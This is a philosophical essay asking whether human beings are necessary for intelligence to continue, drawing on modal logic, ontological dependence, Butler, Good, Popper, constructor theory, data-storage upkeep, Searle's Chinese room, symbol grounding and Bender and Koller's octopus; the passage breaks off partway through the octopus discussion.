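# Are human beings necessary for intelligence to continue?

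## What does it mean to ask whether humans are necessary?

Whether intelligence could continue without human beings is partly a philosophical question and partly an engineering one. "Intelligence" here means an activity, not a test score. It continues as long as some agent stores knowledge, understands it, corrects it, adds to it and maintains the equipment this requires. For most of history people had no reason to distinguish that activity from themselves, since nothing else did much of it. The distinction is now worth making because computers store much of what people have written and AI systems add some results of their own. It also raises a question about value: if intelligence could continue without people, what would that imply about their worth?

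Suppose every human being dies tonight, all at once, and nothing else changes. Tomorrow morning the data centres still have power, the disks hold the same data, and the automatic backups run on schedule. AI systems with work in their queues go on writing code and checking proofs. But nobody is teaching a class, replacing a burnt-out electrical transformer or deciding that one line of research matters more than another. The machines stop later, at times that depend on their power supply. A power station runs until something trips and no operator resets it. Backup generators then run until their tanks are empty, and the AI systems stop working.

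So nearly everything stops, and most of it soon. But logic alone ends only the activities that include people by definition, such as human teaching and human science, and it doesn't follow that teaching and science end. The transformer, for example, stays broken because no machine nearby can replace it. A robot that drives out to the substation and does the job is logically possible, whether or not anyone could build one.

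### Five functions

"Intelligence" is too large a thing to test in one go. It helps to split its continuation into five functions and to put the question to each of them separately:

1. Storing: keeping knowledge in some physical form from which an agent could recover it.
2. Understanding: grasping what the stored material means and what follows from it.
3. Extending: finding out new things, and finding the mistakes in the old ones.
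4. Maintaining: supplying the energy, repairs and replacement parts that the other functions use up.
5. Choosing aims: settling which questions to pursue, what to keep and what all the effort is for.

These functions can easily be separated. A library in an abandoned town stores knowledge and does nothing else. A maintenance crew can keep a laboratory running without understanding the experiments in it. People most often forget the function of choosing aims, perhaps because a person who does research usually picks the problem too, so the two feel like one act. A machine that could solve any problem it was given could extend knowledge, but it would have no occasion to if nobody gave it a problem.

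### Three kinds of necessity

The word "necessary" also needs clarifying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) begins with a list of things that "cannot" happen for different reasons. No one can be both a bachelor and married, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because a law of nature rules it out. One cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast yet.

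Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner, in the same encyclopedia's entry on how people know what is possible, give the standard definitions for logic and physics: a claim is logically necessary if it follows from the laws of logic, and physically necessary if it follows from the laws of nature. The London flight needs a practical counterpart. Write C for "intelligence continues" and H for "human beings exist". To call humans necessary is to assert C → H, "if intelligence continues, then human beings exist", and the kind of necessity depends on what one may use to prove it:

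- logical: the laws of logic and the meanings of the words, nothing more;
- physical: all of that, plus the laws of nature;
- practical, at a date t: all of that, plus the facts about which technology, machines and skills exist at t.

If humans were logically necessary for intelligence to continue, they would also be physically and practically necessary, because adding premises never removes a conclusion. That would settle the question. But practical necessity does not imply physical necessity, and neither implies logical necessity. A coherent description of intelligence continuing without humans is enough to refute logical necessity, while refuting practical necessity requires machines that actually exist and do the work needed to sustain intelligence.

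Understanding seems the best candidate for something logically tied to human beings. Yet a story in which a Martian reads Euclid and spots a gap in one of the proofs is easy to follow and contains no contradiction. Defining "understanding" as something only humans do would make the tie logical, but it would achieve very little, because we would then need a new word for what the Martian did and would have to ask whether *that* could continue.

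Storage is a good test case for physical necessity. No law of physics requires a person to be present for a disk to hold its pattern, and clay tablets kept theirs underground for thousands of years. But every medium wears out, so stored information can last indefinitely only if something copies it or repairs the medium. That requirement is physical, and a machine that copies and repairs would meet it as well as a person would.

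The answer changes for maintenance. In 2026 people still repair the power grid and build the chips, and no collection of machines can take over the whole job, so humans are currently necessary in practice for this function. (Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, calls a population of machines that could take over "self-sufficient AI".) Two people who disagree about whether intelligence needs humans may both be right if one means practical necessity and the other means logical necessity.

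Anyone who claims that humans are necessary in practice should say for what period, and supporters of such claims often acknowledge this. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist and early advocate of interactive computing, conceded in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that in the distant future thinking might belong "to machines alone". Before that, he expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers working closely together would make the main intellectual advances. He cited an Air Force study group that thought machines might do much serious military problem-solving on their own by about 1980. That date was badly wrong, but Licklider was right to limit his claim to a particular kind of work and to the period before machines could do it alone.

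Many philosophers recognise a further kind of necessity, called metaphysical necessity, which matters for the debate about understanding. It took empirical work to discover that gold has atomic number 79, and nobody could have learned it from the word "gold" alone. Yet on the view that Saul Kripke made famous, a substance with a different atomic number wouldn't be gold. A philosopher who holds that only living tissue can understand anything may be making this kind of claim about the nature of understanding, and a coherent-sounding story about machines would not refute it. The claim needs its own argument. Even if that argument succeeded, it would rule out machines but wouldn't show that humans are necessary, since other animals, and whatever might evolve from them, are living tissue too.

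### Where knowledge came from and what keeps it going

People wrote the textbooks, built the computers and produced most of the text from which AI systems learned. These facts concern how knowledge began, and it does not follow from them that intelligence needs people to continue.

A standard philosophical example of the difference is the sentence "Children ontologically depend on their parents" (roughly, they could not exist without them). Tuomas Tahko and E. J. Lowe discuss it in their encyclopedia entry *Ontological Dependence*. A child could not have come into existence if her parents had never existed, but once she is born, she can go on living after they die. Galton (2016), in *On Generically Dependent Entities*, uses the philosopher Amie Thomasson's terms for this distinction. A thing depends *historically* on whatever it needs to come into being, and *constantly* on whatever it needs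 at every moment of its existence.

In notation, let K(t) mean that a body of knowledge is in use at time t, and H(t) that human beings exist at t. The box □ means "necessarily". Then the strongest possible claim about origin, and the claim about continuation, are these:

Origin: □[K(t) → H(s) for some time s no later than t]

Continuation: □[K(t) → H(t)]

The claim about origin does not entail the claim about continuation. Suppose humans exist until tonight and machines use the knowledge tomorrow. The condition on origin would be met because humans existed earlier, but the condition on continuation would not, because no humans would exist while the machines used the knowledge.

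Even the claim about origin is stronger than the facts support. Humans worked out the chemistry in the textbooks, but that does not show that only humans could have done so. Galton remarks that the very same cake might have been made with different eggs, whereas a child of different parents would have been a different child. A theorem seems more like the cake, since other mathematicians, perhaps of another species, could have proved it first.

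In *To become truly intelligent, machines depend on human ingenuity*, published in the Swiss magazine *Schweizer Monat*, Sam Ginn argues that today's language models lack consciousness and intentionality, and that faith in intelligent machines is really faith in the clever people who will one day supply what is missing. He may be right, but his claim is about how machines become intelligent. He doesn't claim that they will always need people, and he expects humanity to pass the baton at some point.

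The distinction doesn't settle the question by itself, because some things depend constantly on what produced them. One of Galton's examples is a smile, which cannot outlast the face. The dispute is whether knowledge can outlast people, as a child can outlive its parents, or depends on them constantly, like the smile. If a text means something only while a human reader is there to interpret it, then the example of children outliving their parents doesn't show that meaning can outlast people.

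### "Someone must understand"

A second mistake is to infer that humans must understand because someone must. If intelligence continues, then by definition someone understands something, but it doesn't follow that anyone in particular must. The inference is easy to make because humanity is the only obvious candidate.

Logicians call this a quantifier shift. The *Quantifier-Shift Fallacy* entry in Fallacy Files, an online catalogue of bad arguments, gives the usual example: everybody loves someone, therefore there is somebody whom everyone loves. The error is easy to miss in English because one sentence can have both meanings. *Quantifier Scope Ambiguities*, a survey by the linguists Katalin Kiss and Jürgen Pafel, gives the example "Some of us always showed up", which can mean either that the same few members came every time or that somebody came every time, possibly a different person on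 each occasion.

For the notation, let x range over kinds of being (humans, machines, other animals), let U(x) mean that x understands, and consider only the cases in which intelligence continues. The two claims are:

□∃x U(x): necessarily, there is some kind that understands.

∃x □U(x): there is some kind that necessarily understands.

Two imagined worlds show that the inference fails. In one of them only humans understand anything, and in the other only machines do. Some kind of being understands in each world, so necessity attaches to there being an understander. But no single kind understands in both, so no kind has to be the one. (The reverse inference is valid: if humans necessarily understood, then necessarily someone would.)

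The same contrast appears in the literature on dependence. Tahko and Lowe write rigid dependence as □(Ex → Ey), which means that, necessarily, if x exists then y exists. Generic dependence is □(Ex → ∃y Fy), which means that, necessarily, if x exists then some F exists. A living organism needs cells, but it survives the loss of any one of them as long as others take over. Galton adds the examples of a queue, which needs people but no particular people, and a poem, which needs a bearer such as a printed page, a recording, or the brain of someone who knows it by heart, though any one of them is enough. By definition, intelligence depends generically on beings that understand. Showing that it depends rigidly on *humans* requires further evidence that nothing else could fill the role.

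It is easy to slip from "someone must understand physics" to "a human being must understand physics" because, until recently, everyone who understood physics was human. That is decent evidence that humans were practically necessary during that time. It is weak evidence that logic or physics requires them, just as centuries without aircraft were weak evidence that heavy machines cannot fly. Someone may yet show that only humans understand, but that conclusion does not follow from the claim that someone must.

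### Butler and Good

The thought experiment about everyone dying is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. His half-joking letter applied Darwin's *Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to levers, watches and steam engines. He wrote that we "are ourselves creating our own successors". He then imagined that all the animals in Great Britain except man died while foreign trade was cut off. He thought the loss of human life would be fearful, and that if mankind ceased, "the machines would be as badly off or even worse".

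His reasons were practical. He argued that machines need people to feed them, repair them and bring their young into the world, and that they depend on man for the continuance of their species "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed". People would therefore be necessary only for a time, though he did not say how long. He was also inconsistent. Earlier in the letter he says that reproduction "will remain always in our hands", but a few sentences later he says that machines may acquire reproductive organs, since people have every interest in helping them do so.

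Butler returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has banned advanced machinery. *The Book of the Machines*, the chapter that presents the treatise behind the ban, describes one locomotive whistling to another, which hears the warning only through its driver's ears. The treatise suggests that machines may one day hear for themselves, so that the driver's ears are "no longer needed". It adds that machines only appear to lack a reproductive system. The next chapter explains this by comparing them to red clover, which has a reproductive system even though it needs the bumblebee to reproduce. People do for machines what the bee does for clover. The comparison makes people a necessary part of how machines reproduce, but one could reply that they might be replaceable in that role, since a gardener with a small brush can also pollinate clover.

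Butler still gave people a role as breeders and mechanics, but I. J. Good, a British mathematician, expected them to become unnecessary as inventors. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good therefore expected ultraintelligent machines to produce all later machines, and called the first one "the last invention that man need ever make".

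"Need" is the important word in that phrase. Good's argument covers only one of the five functions, extending knowledge, and concludes that people would no longer be practically necessary for it once a certain machine existed. It leaves open whether people would still be needed for other work, such as mining ore and repairing cables. It also requires the machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition people tend to omit when they quote it. Six years earlier, in the IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had predicted that people would no longer need to work, and that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In Good's account, then, machines would take over research, but people would choose the machines' aims,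 at least at first.

### Being needed and being worth something

Butler also thought the machines would treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because the machines would depend on people. That reason for kindness would disappear once the machines could reproduce by themselves.

The reasoning conflates two kinds of value. Something has functional value because of a job it does, and any substitute that does the job equally well has the same functional value. Intrinsic worth, which Immanuel Kant and many after him call dignity, is the worth a person has apart from any job. When an automatic lamp replaced a lighthouse keeper, it had the same functional value to passing ships, but nobody thought it became less wrong to let the keeper drown.

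## Is stored knowledge still knowledge if no human knows it?

Storage seems the easiest of the five functions to continue without people. If everyone died overnight, the disks in data centres would hold the same patterns the next morning. But many philosophers would deny that the disks held any knowledge, because they think knowledge has to be known by somebody. If they are right, human knowledge would end when the last person died, even though the patterns remained.

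Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, thought they were wrong. Popper, in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, a lecture he published in 1968, distinguished three "worlds":

- World 1 contains physical objects and states, such as stones, brains and disks.
- World 2 contains mental states, such as pains, beliefs and decisions.
- World 3 contains the contents of thought, such as theories, problems, arguments and works of art.

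Popper placed a printed copy of *Hamlet* in world 1, the experience of reading it in world 2, and the play that all the copies share in world 3. He thought the word "knowledge" had two senses, corresponding to worlds 2 and 3. The first is a state of mind, as in "I know you are trying to provoke me." The second refers to theories and arguments, as when an examiner certifies that a thesis is a contribution to knowledge. Popper called this second kind *objective knowledge* and held that it can exist without a knower.

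He expected opponents to reply that theories and books merely express states of mind and help to produce similar states in other people. He gave a fuller answer ten years later in *Three Worlds* (Popper, 1978), where he pointed out that Einstein published the special theory of relativity in 1905 and only afterwards deduced from it the result now written E = mc². The formula followed from the theory before Einstein thought of it, and the theory may have other consequences that nobody will ever work out. So the content of the theory can't be the same thing as anyone's thinking about it.

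That much seems right. Popper also concluded that contents are as real as physical forces, because people use them to change the physical world. This is more contentious, since a materialist will say that brains and printed pages cause all of those changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes his development of the idea as "novel but controversial". But the question about storage doesn't depend on it, because a materialist can agree that there is a fact about what follows from a theory, whether or not anyone has derived it.

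Popper thought world 3 includes theories that nobody has ever produced, so burning a library would not remove anything from it. The fire would destroy the means of reaching the library's contents. For intelligence to continue, some agent must be able to recover those contents from a physical copy, and their abstract existence in world 3 doesn't help with that.

### Books without readers

Popper blamed the opposing view on a feeling that a book without a reader is just paper with black spots on it. He replied that a wasps' nest is still a wasps' nest after the wasps have left. He also gave the example of a nesting box in his garden, which birds ignored for years until some blue tits inspected it, began to build and soon gave up. Whether the box suited blue tits, he argued, was an objective matter even in the years when birds ignored it.

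His next example removes the author as well. A computer calculates and prints a series of books of logarithms, perhaps to 50 decimal places. Libraries receive the books but find them too cumbersome to use, and nobody ever looks at many of the figures. Each figure still represents a mathematical theorem. Popper then supposes that the human race perishes and that civilised successors, either animals from this planet or visitors from space, find the tables and decipher them. He concludes that a book needs only to be capable of being understood "by somebody", even if it has no thinking author and nobody ever reads it.

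This makes being a book a disposition, like being soluble. A sugar lump is soluble even if it never touches water. In the terms used earlier, objective knowledge depends generically on a *possible* reader, and Popper does not restrict that reader's species.

How much this establishes depends on what "could be understood" means. If any logically possible reader will do, then the condition is far too easy to meet. Consider a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a method that combines each letter with a secret random one. For every possible message of the same length, there is some key that would turn the encrypted text into that message. Once the real key is gone, no reader can tell which message was the right one, however clever the reader is. A disk encrypted in this way could be in perfect physical condition and hold nothing that a successor could recover. (Everyday disk encryption uses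 shorter keys and is weaker in theory, but losing the key has much the same effect in practice.)

A better reading is that someone could understand the book from the marks on the page and whatever else survives. The successors Popper imagines would have a good chance of understanding the logarithm tables, since regularities in the numbers reveal the notation. They would have less chance with a compressed video file if no description of its format survived. So storing knowledge means keeping keys, format descriptions and dictionaries as well as the marks. Whether the marks mean anything before the successors arrive is a separate question.

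### What kind of learner?

Popper's two thought experiments, adapted from his earlier book *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, include people who can learn from stored knowledge. In the first, a catastrophe destroys all machines and tools, along with everyone's learning, including the knowledge of how to use machines and tools. The libraries and "our capacity to learn from them" survive. Popper thinks that after much suffering our world may get going again. In the second, the catastrophe also destroys the libraries, and he expects no re-emergence of civilisation "for many millennia".

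The two cases differ only in whether the libraries survive, so the libraries must account for the difference in outcome. Nobody in either case remembers how to build a machine. This is a good argument that stored contents matter apart from what anyone currently knows, at least for a reader who shares Popper's intuition about the outcomes. (He offers no evidence for "many millennia".) But both cases contain people who can learn, and he never removes or replaces them. Adding the missing cases gives six:

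| | Human learners | Machine learners | No learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Libraries survive** | Popper's first experiment: civilisation may recover | Not considered by Popper: recovery if the machines can learn from the books and act on what they learn | No recovery; the books stay readable until they decay |
| **Libraries destroyed** | Popper's second experiment: no recovery for many millennia | Not considered by Popper: the machines must rediscover everything | No recovery, and nothing left to read |

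The right-hand column shows that libraries are not enough for recovery without a learner, and the left-hand column shows that a human learner is enough. Popper's experiments don't settle the middle column. If a machine could learn from the books and act on them as well as the survivors could, it would bring about the same recovery, but a thought experiment can't show whether anyone can build such a machine.

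The language model in the middle column should be allowed to keep its ability to read, even though that ability comes from training and the catastrophe wipes out all learning. The human survivors can read only because somebody taught them, and Popper implicitly exempts literacy from the catastrophe when he lets them keep the capacity to learn from books. A trained model does raise a different difficulty, because it also retains some of the content of its training text. That makes it partly a library, so destroying every library would mean destroying the model too.

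Popper would have been doubtful about the machines. In *Three Worlds* he says that theories change the physical world only after a mind has grasped them, and that human understanding "seems to be quite indispensable". His example is the atom bomb, which no one could build until physicists had taken an interest in relativity, worked out its consequences and grasped them. He accepts that computers can work out the consequences of a theory, but adds that people have to construct and program them first. He also emphatically denies that computers can think.

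The example of the bomb shows that somebody had to understand relativity, but concluding that it had to be a human being would repeat the quantifier shift. Popper's point about programming concerns where the machines came from. He also argues that consciousness has a biological function and that a machine is unlikely to become conscious unless it needs to be. He therefore expects conscious machines only if people first create artificial life, including something like self-moving animals that require a pilot. This is a conjecture about how hard it would be to make a conscious machine, and he says that after the moon landings one should not be dogmatic about what people can achieve. Even if the conjecture is right, the visitors from space in his own example could still read the logarithm tables.

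### Knowledge as justified true belief

The traditional alternative to Popper's account defines knowledge as justified true belief. A subject S knows that p if and only if

1. p is true,
2. S believes that p, and
3. S is justified in believing that p.

Popper saw this way of thinking in Locke, Berkeley and Hume, who in his view treated knowledge as belief supported by evidence, especially from the senses. Edmund Gettier made a problem with the definition famous in 1963. Suppose someone glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right. She has a justified true belief about the time, but she doesn't seem to know it. Philosophers have proposed many repairs, most of which add to the three conditions or strengthen them, and the repairs usually still require a knower.

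On this definition, a library has no knowledge because it has no beliefs. After the last person dies, the books still contain truths, but nobody knows them. If successors later read the books and come to believe those truths for good reasons, the truths are known again. Until then, the books and disks hold only material from which someone could regain knowledge.

But S is a variable, and the three conditions don't require S to be human. A crow that watches another crow hide food, and later goes to the right place, plausibly has a justified true belief about where the food is. Popper's visitors from space would easily meet the conditions too. Anyone who wants only human beings to count has to add a fourth condition, that S is human, and then explain what the crow and the visitors lack.

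Belief is the hardest condition of knowledge for a machine to meet. If a belief is a disposition to act as though something were true, which is roughly how Popper describes it, then a machine that plans and answers questions on the basis of p comes close to believing p. If believing requires conscious conviction, a machine must be conscious to know anything. Justification is a smaller obstacle. Some philosophers think a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and machines can run such processes. Others think the believer must have access to reasons and be able to assess them, which is harder for a machine but doesn't require the believer to be human.

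Suppose that after humanity is gone, a machine proves a new theorem and stores the proof where nothing will ever read it. Popper would say that objective knowledge has grown. A defender of justified true belief would say that whether it has grown depends on whether the machine believes the theorem. They could still agree about everything that physically happened. Popper wasn't much troubled by such disputes. He said it was "of no interest" whether he was entitled to call the figures in the logarithm tables "objective knowledge".

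The choice of definition matters for deciding what to preserve. Newton's theory of gravitation is, strictly speaking, false, so nobody can know it in the traditional sense, although people can know that it gives good answers for slow-moving objects in weak gravity. Popper's world 3 includes false theories, open problems and unfinished arguments. A successor who inherited only a list of truths, with no record of the questions they answered or the theories that failed, would struggle to do research. Popper's notion therefore covers more of what would have to survive for intelligence to continue.

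### The missing critic

Popper thought the traditional definition described scientists badly because they often neither know nor believe the theories they work on. He replaced "S knows p" with a list of what a scientist, S, does: S tries to understand p, tries to think of alternatives to p, proposes an experimental test for p, and criticises his own latest solution. This describes research much better, but everything on the list is still something S does.

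*The Devaluation of the Subject in Popper's Theory of World 3* (2016), published in *Philosophy of the Social Sciences*, argues that Popper never reconciled the independence of knowledge with the creative role of the critical subject, the person who invents theories and finds fault with them. The paper claims that by taking the subject out of knowledge, he undermined the activity that makes knowledge grow, and so suppressed the most interesting part of his own philosophy.

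The objection fits the title of Popper's lecture better than its contents. One of his supporting theses is that objective knowledge grows through interaction between ourselves and world 3. Near the end he warns against stopping at the independence of knowledge, and says that the relation between people and their work matters more. He also compares scientists to masons working on a cathedral, which suggests how knowledge can be independent of people and still need them to grow. The cathedral stands when the masons go home, but it doesn't get any taller. Similarly, a theory can have content that nobody is thinking about, but adding to it or correcting it takes someone who can criticise it.

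The objection shows that storage is a small part of what we want to continue, not that storage requires a subject. If libraries were perfectly preserved but no critics remained, every mistake in them would go uncorrected.

Popper's account also doesn't tie criticism to any particular critic. He thought that putting an idea into language allowed people who had no part in producing it to criticize it. He quotes Edmund Burke, the British statesman, who said that every plan he had seen had been improved by the observations of people with much less understanding than those who made it. Popper was thinking of human critics, but if such people can offer useful criticism, it's hard to see why a machine that finds real errors couldn't.

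### Knowledge that keeps itself in existence

Popper counts his unread logarithm tables as knowledge for as long as they remain decipherable, but he says little about how they survive. The physicists David Deutsch and Chiara Marletto make persistence part of the definition of knowledge. They start from constructor theory, a proposal to express the laws of physics as statements about which transformations are possible, which are impossible, and why. A *constructor* is anything that can cause a transformation and keep its ability to cause it again. Catalysts and car factories are good approximations.

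Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, defines knowledge as information which, once it has a physical form in a suitable environment, "tends to cause itself to remain so". He takes from Popper the idea that knowledge can exist without anyone who knows it. His first example is the genes in an organism, which cause their surroundings to turn raw materials into another organism with the same genes. This keeps the genes in existence while less successful variants disappear.

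Deutsch's other example is the ship of Theseus, which the Athenians are said to have preserved as a monument by replacing each plank that decayed. He argues that information preserves the ship, because nothing else lasts throughout. The planks are replaced, and each generation of Athenians dies. The Athenians need a blueprint to stop the ship's shape drifting, but the scroll it is written on also decays, so someone has to maintain it. The lasting information is in the scroll and in the ideas that make people go on repairing the ship. Those ideas must include some way of getting each new generation to accept them and reject rival ideas.

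Marletto's *Constructor Theory of Life* (2014) calls information of this kind "information with causal power" and explains that information requires physical laws that allow it to pass from one medium to another. This is why the blueprint can move from an old scroll to a new one, or to a disk. The definition doesn't require people to do the copying. Deutsch thinks people have to create the knowledge behind almost every possible transformation, but by "people" he means "intelligent beings".

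By Deutsch's definition, a computer virus that spreads well contains knowledge, at least of how to get itself copied. A correct proof in a forgotten drawer may not, since it does nothing to preserve itself. Deutsch would reply that the environment matters, and that among mathematicians the proof would survive criticism that would eliminate a faulty one. His definition and Popper's still seem to give different answers for the unread logarithm tables. The tables could be understood, which is enough for Popper, but it is hard to see how they would cause anyone to reprint them.

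This theory of knowledge is also still under development, as Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral (2026) say in *Tests of constructor theory*. They stress that knowledge is more than stored information, because it can cause or prevent changes, including changes to itself. They conjecture that systems which deteriorate less in a noisy environment must contain more knowledge. To test this, they suggest exposing living or artificial self-maintaining systems to disturbances such as heat or radiation, measuring how fast the systems deteriorate, and comparing the results with an estimate of the knowledge inside them, such as their capacity to correct errors. The experiment is only an outline, and nobody has yet reported doing it.

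### Storage takes work

The point about the ship applies even if you reject this definition of knowledge, because every storage medium eventually needs repair or copying. Common media differ mainly in how often they need it. The following lifetimes are rough.

Data centre operators often plan to replace hard disks after about five years. Until then, the disks need power, cooling and a system to detect failures. Manufacturers commonly rate magnetic tape for about 30 years in cool, dry storage, and a tape on a shelf uses no electricity. But a new tape drive may read only the last generation or two of tapes, or no older tapes at all, so archives have to copy their data to newer tapes well before the old ones wear out. Glass lasts far longer. Microsoft's Project Silica, which uses lasers to write data inside glass plates, aims for lifetimes of 10,000 years or more. Researchers estimate such lifetimes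 by heating samples and extrapolating. The plates need no power or copying, but reading them requires a suitable microscope and software to decode the images.

A calculation shows how much the upkeep matters. Suppose three disks hold the same data, and each has a 2 per cent chance of failing in any year, independently of the others and of its age. This is a generous assumption, because real disks wear out. If nobody touches them for 500 years, the chance that a particular disk still works is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and the chance that at least one of the three does is about 1 in 8,000.

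Now suppose that once a year something checks the disks and replaces any that have failed, copying the data from one that still works. The data disappear only if all three disks fail in the same year, which has a probability of 0.02³, or 0.000008. Over 500 years, the risk of losing everything is about 0.4 per cent. All of the improvement comes from checking and copying. Software can do most of that, and a robot arm could swap the disks. The system would need about 30 new disks over the 500 years, so somebody or something would have to keep making them.

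Glass avoids most of this work, but it preserves random digits just as well as physics. A glass library made in 1880 would have described the luminiferous ether, the invisible medium that physicists then thought carried light. That mistake would remain uncorrected 10,000 years later unless a reader could work out that it was wrong.

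## Does meaning depend on human interpreters?

A reader who corrects a book has to know what the book is about. The most promising argument that humans are *logically* necessary starts from this point. The argument is that a machine's symbols have meaning only because people interpret them, so a world without people would contain marks but no knowledge.

Philosophers call meaning of this sort *derived*. A red flag on a beach means that swimming is dangerous only because people use it that way. A swimmer's fear of drowning seems different, since it is about drowning whether or not anybody interprets it. Philosophers say that her fear has *original*, or intrinsic, meaning. The argument then runs:

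1. A machine's symbols have only derived meaning.
2. Derived meaning requires an interpreter.
3. Only human beings can be interpreters.
4. So without human beings, a machine's symbols mean nothing.

Most of the literature is about the first premise, but the conclusion about human beings depends on the third.

Suppose that people have died out and a society of machines has inherited their table of the melting points of metals. The table gives 372.5 °C for lead because a typist swapped two digits. Relying on this figure, a machine fits a lead seal to a pipe that runs at 350 °C, and the seal melts. Other machines then melt fresh samples, get 327.5 °C every time, and change the entry. They seem to have corrected a mistake about lead. But the old entry was a mistake only if it was about lead, and if the marks meant nothing, the machines have just replaced one shape with another.

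One reply is that derived meaning can outlast its interpreters. The last dated inscription in Egyptian hieroglyphs is from AD 394, and for most of the time between then and the 1820s nobody could read them. Few people would say that the inscriptions meant nothing during that time. So perhaps derived meaning needs interpreters only in order to arise. In that case, the entries people wrote would keep their meaning. It is less clear that the new figure for lead would mean anything, since no human being ever wrote or read it, so we need to know what original meaning requires and whether the machines could have it.

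### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, gave the most famous argument that they couldn't. His target was a program by Roger Schank at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story never mentions this. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story. Searle disagreed, for these reasons:

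1. Imagine Searle, who knows no Chinese, locked in a room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match Chinese symbols by their shapes and which ones to hand back.
2. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions". They call the rules "the program" and the symbols he returns "answers".
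3. He becomes so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
4. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
5. He has done everything that a computer running the program does, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* says the wider target of Searle's argument is functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is its causal role, not the material that plays it. Searle concluded that whatever intentionality, or "aboutness", computers seem to have is "solely in the minds" of the people who program and use them. In the machine society those people are dead, so on Searle's view the entry for lead would not be about anything.

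According to the *systems reply*, the man in the room is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this doesn't show that nothing inside him understands it, since your immune system can recognise a virus that you couldn't. Searle also argued that the part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which, but this is exactly what his opponents deny. He is more convincing when he says that the right inputs and outputs can't be sufficient by themselves, because under some description his stomach processes information too.

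The *robot reply* is closer to the machine society. It supposes that the computer is inside a robot with a television camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causal connections to the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* notes that this is in the spirit of theories on which words refer to things through such connections. Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this. In our example, he would receive symbols from a thermometer, follow his rules and produce "327.5" without knowing that lead was involved.

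Even if he is right about all of this, he requires only that a thing have causal powers equal to those of the brain, not that it be human. He finds it natural to attribute intentionality to apes, monkeys and dogs. He allows that Martians might have it with brains made of different stuff, and compares this to asking whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. He also says that an artificial machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could obviously think. On his view, then, a Martian metallurgist with those causal powers could take over the table and mean lead by "lead".

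His argument would have major practical consequences, though. If no computer can understand anything just by running a program, then today's AI systems can't take over understanding from people, however good their answers are. People would remain necessary for it in practice until someone built the right kind of machine or another species learned to read.

### Symbol grounding

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the narrower problem of how a system's symbols could mean something to the system itself, known as the *symbol grounding problem*. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains it with his example of someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each definition she looks up is another string of unfamiliar symbols, so she never learns what any of them mean, because nothing connects them to the world. According to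 *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022), the meaning of a system's symbols must not be parasitic on the meanings in our heads, as it is with the symbols in a book, which mean something to readers but not to the book.

Unlike Searle, Harnad was hopeful about machines. He proposed to ground the basic symbols in two kinds of sensory representation. Iconic representations are like copies of the shapes that objects project onto the senses, and categorical representations pick out the constant features that a system uses to sort objects into categories. The machines in our example could have both. A camera records a dull grey ingot, a balance gives its density, and together these distinguish lead from tin, which connects the symbol "lead" to the machines' ability to identify lead.

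Researchers dispute whether that is enough. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls Harnad's problem ill-posed and cites the AI researcher Luc Steels's paper "The symbol grounding problem has been solved". *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) finds that none of the many proposed solutions really explains how a symbol comes to be about something. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that tying words to sensory images only ties one representation to another, which leaves unexplained what makes the images about lead. Whoever is right, Harnad's condition requires senses and the ability to sort things. If it excludes anything, it excludes systems that have only text, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still treats text as ungrounded.

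### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the point to language models. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents (what a speaker wants to get across). M contains the pair (e, i) if a speaker can use e to evoke i, and understanding an expression means recovering i from e. They argue that a system that has encountered only expressions can't work out the intents, however much text it gets.

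In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and impersonates B. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that sort of thing. But when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer, because it has no idea what sticks or bears are.

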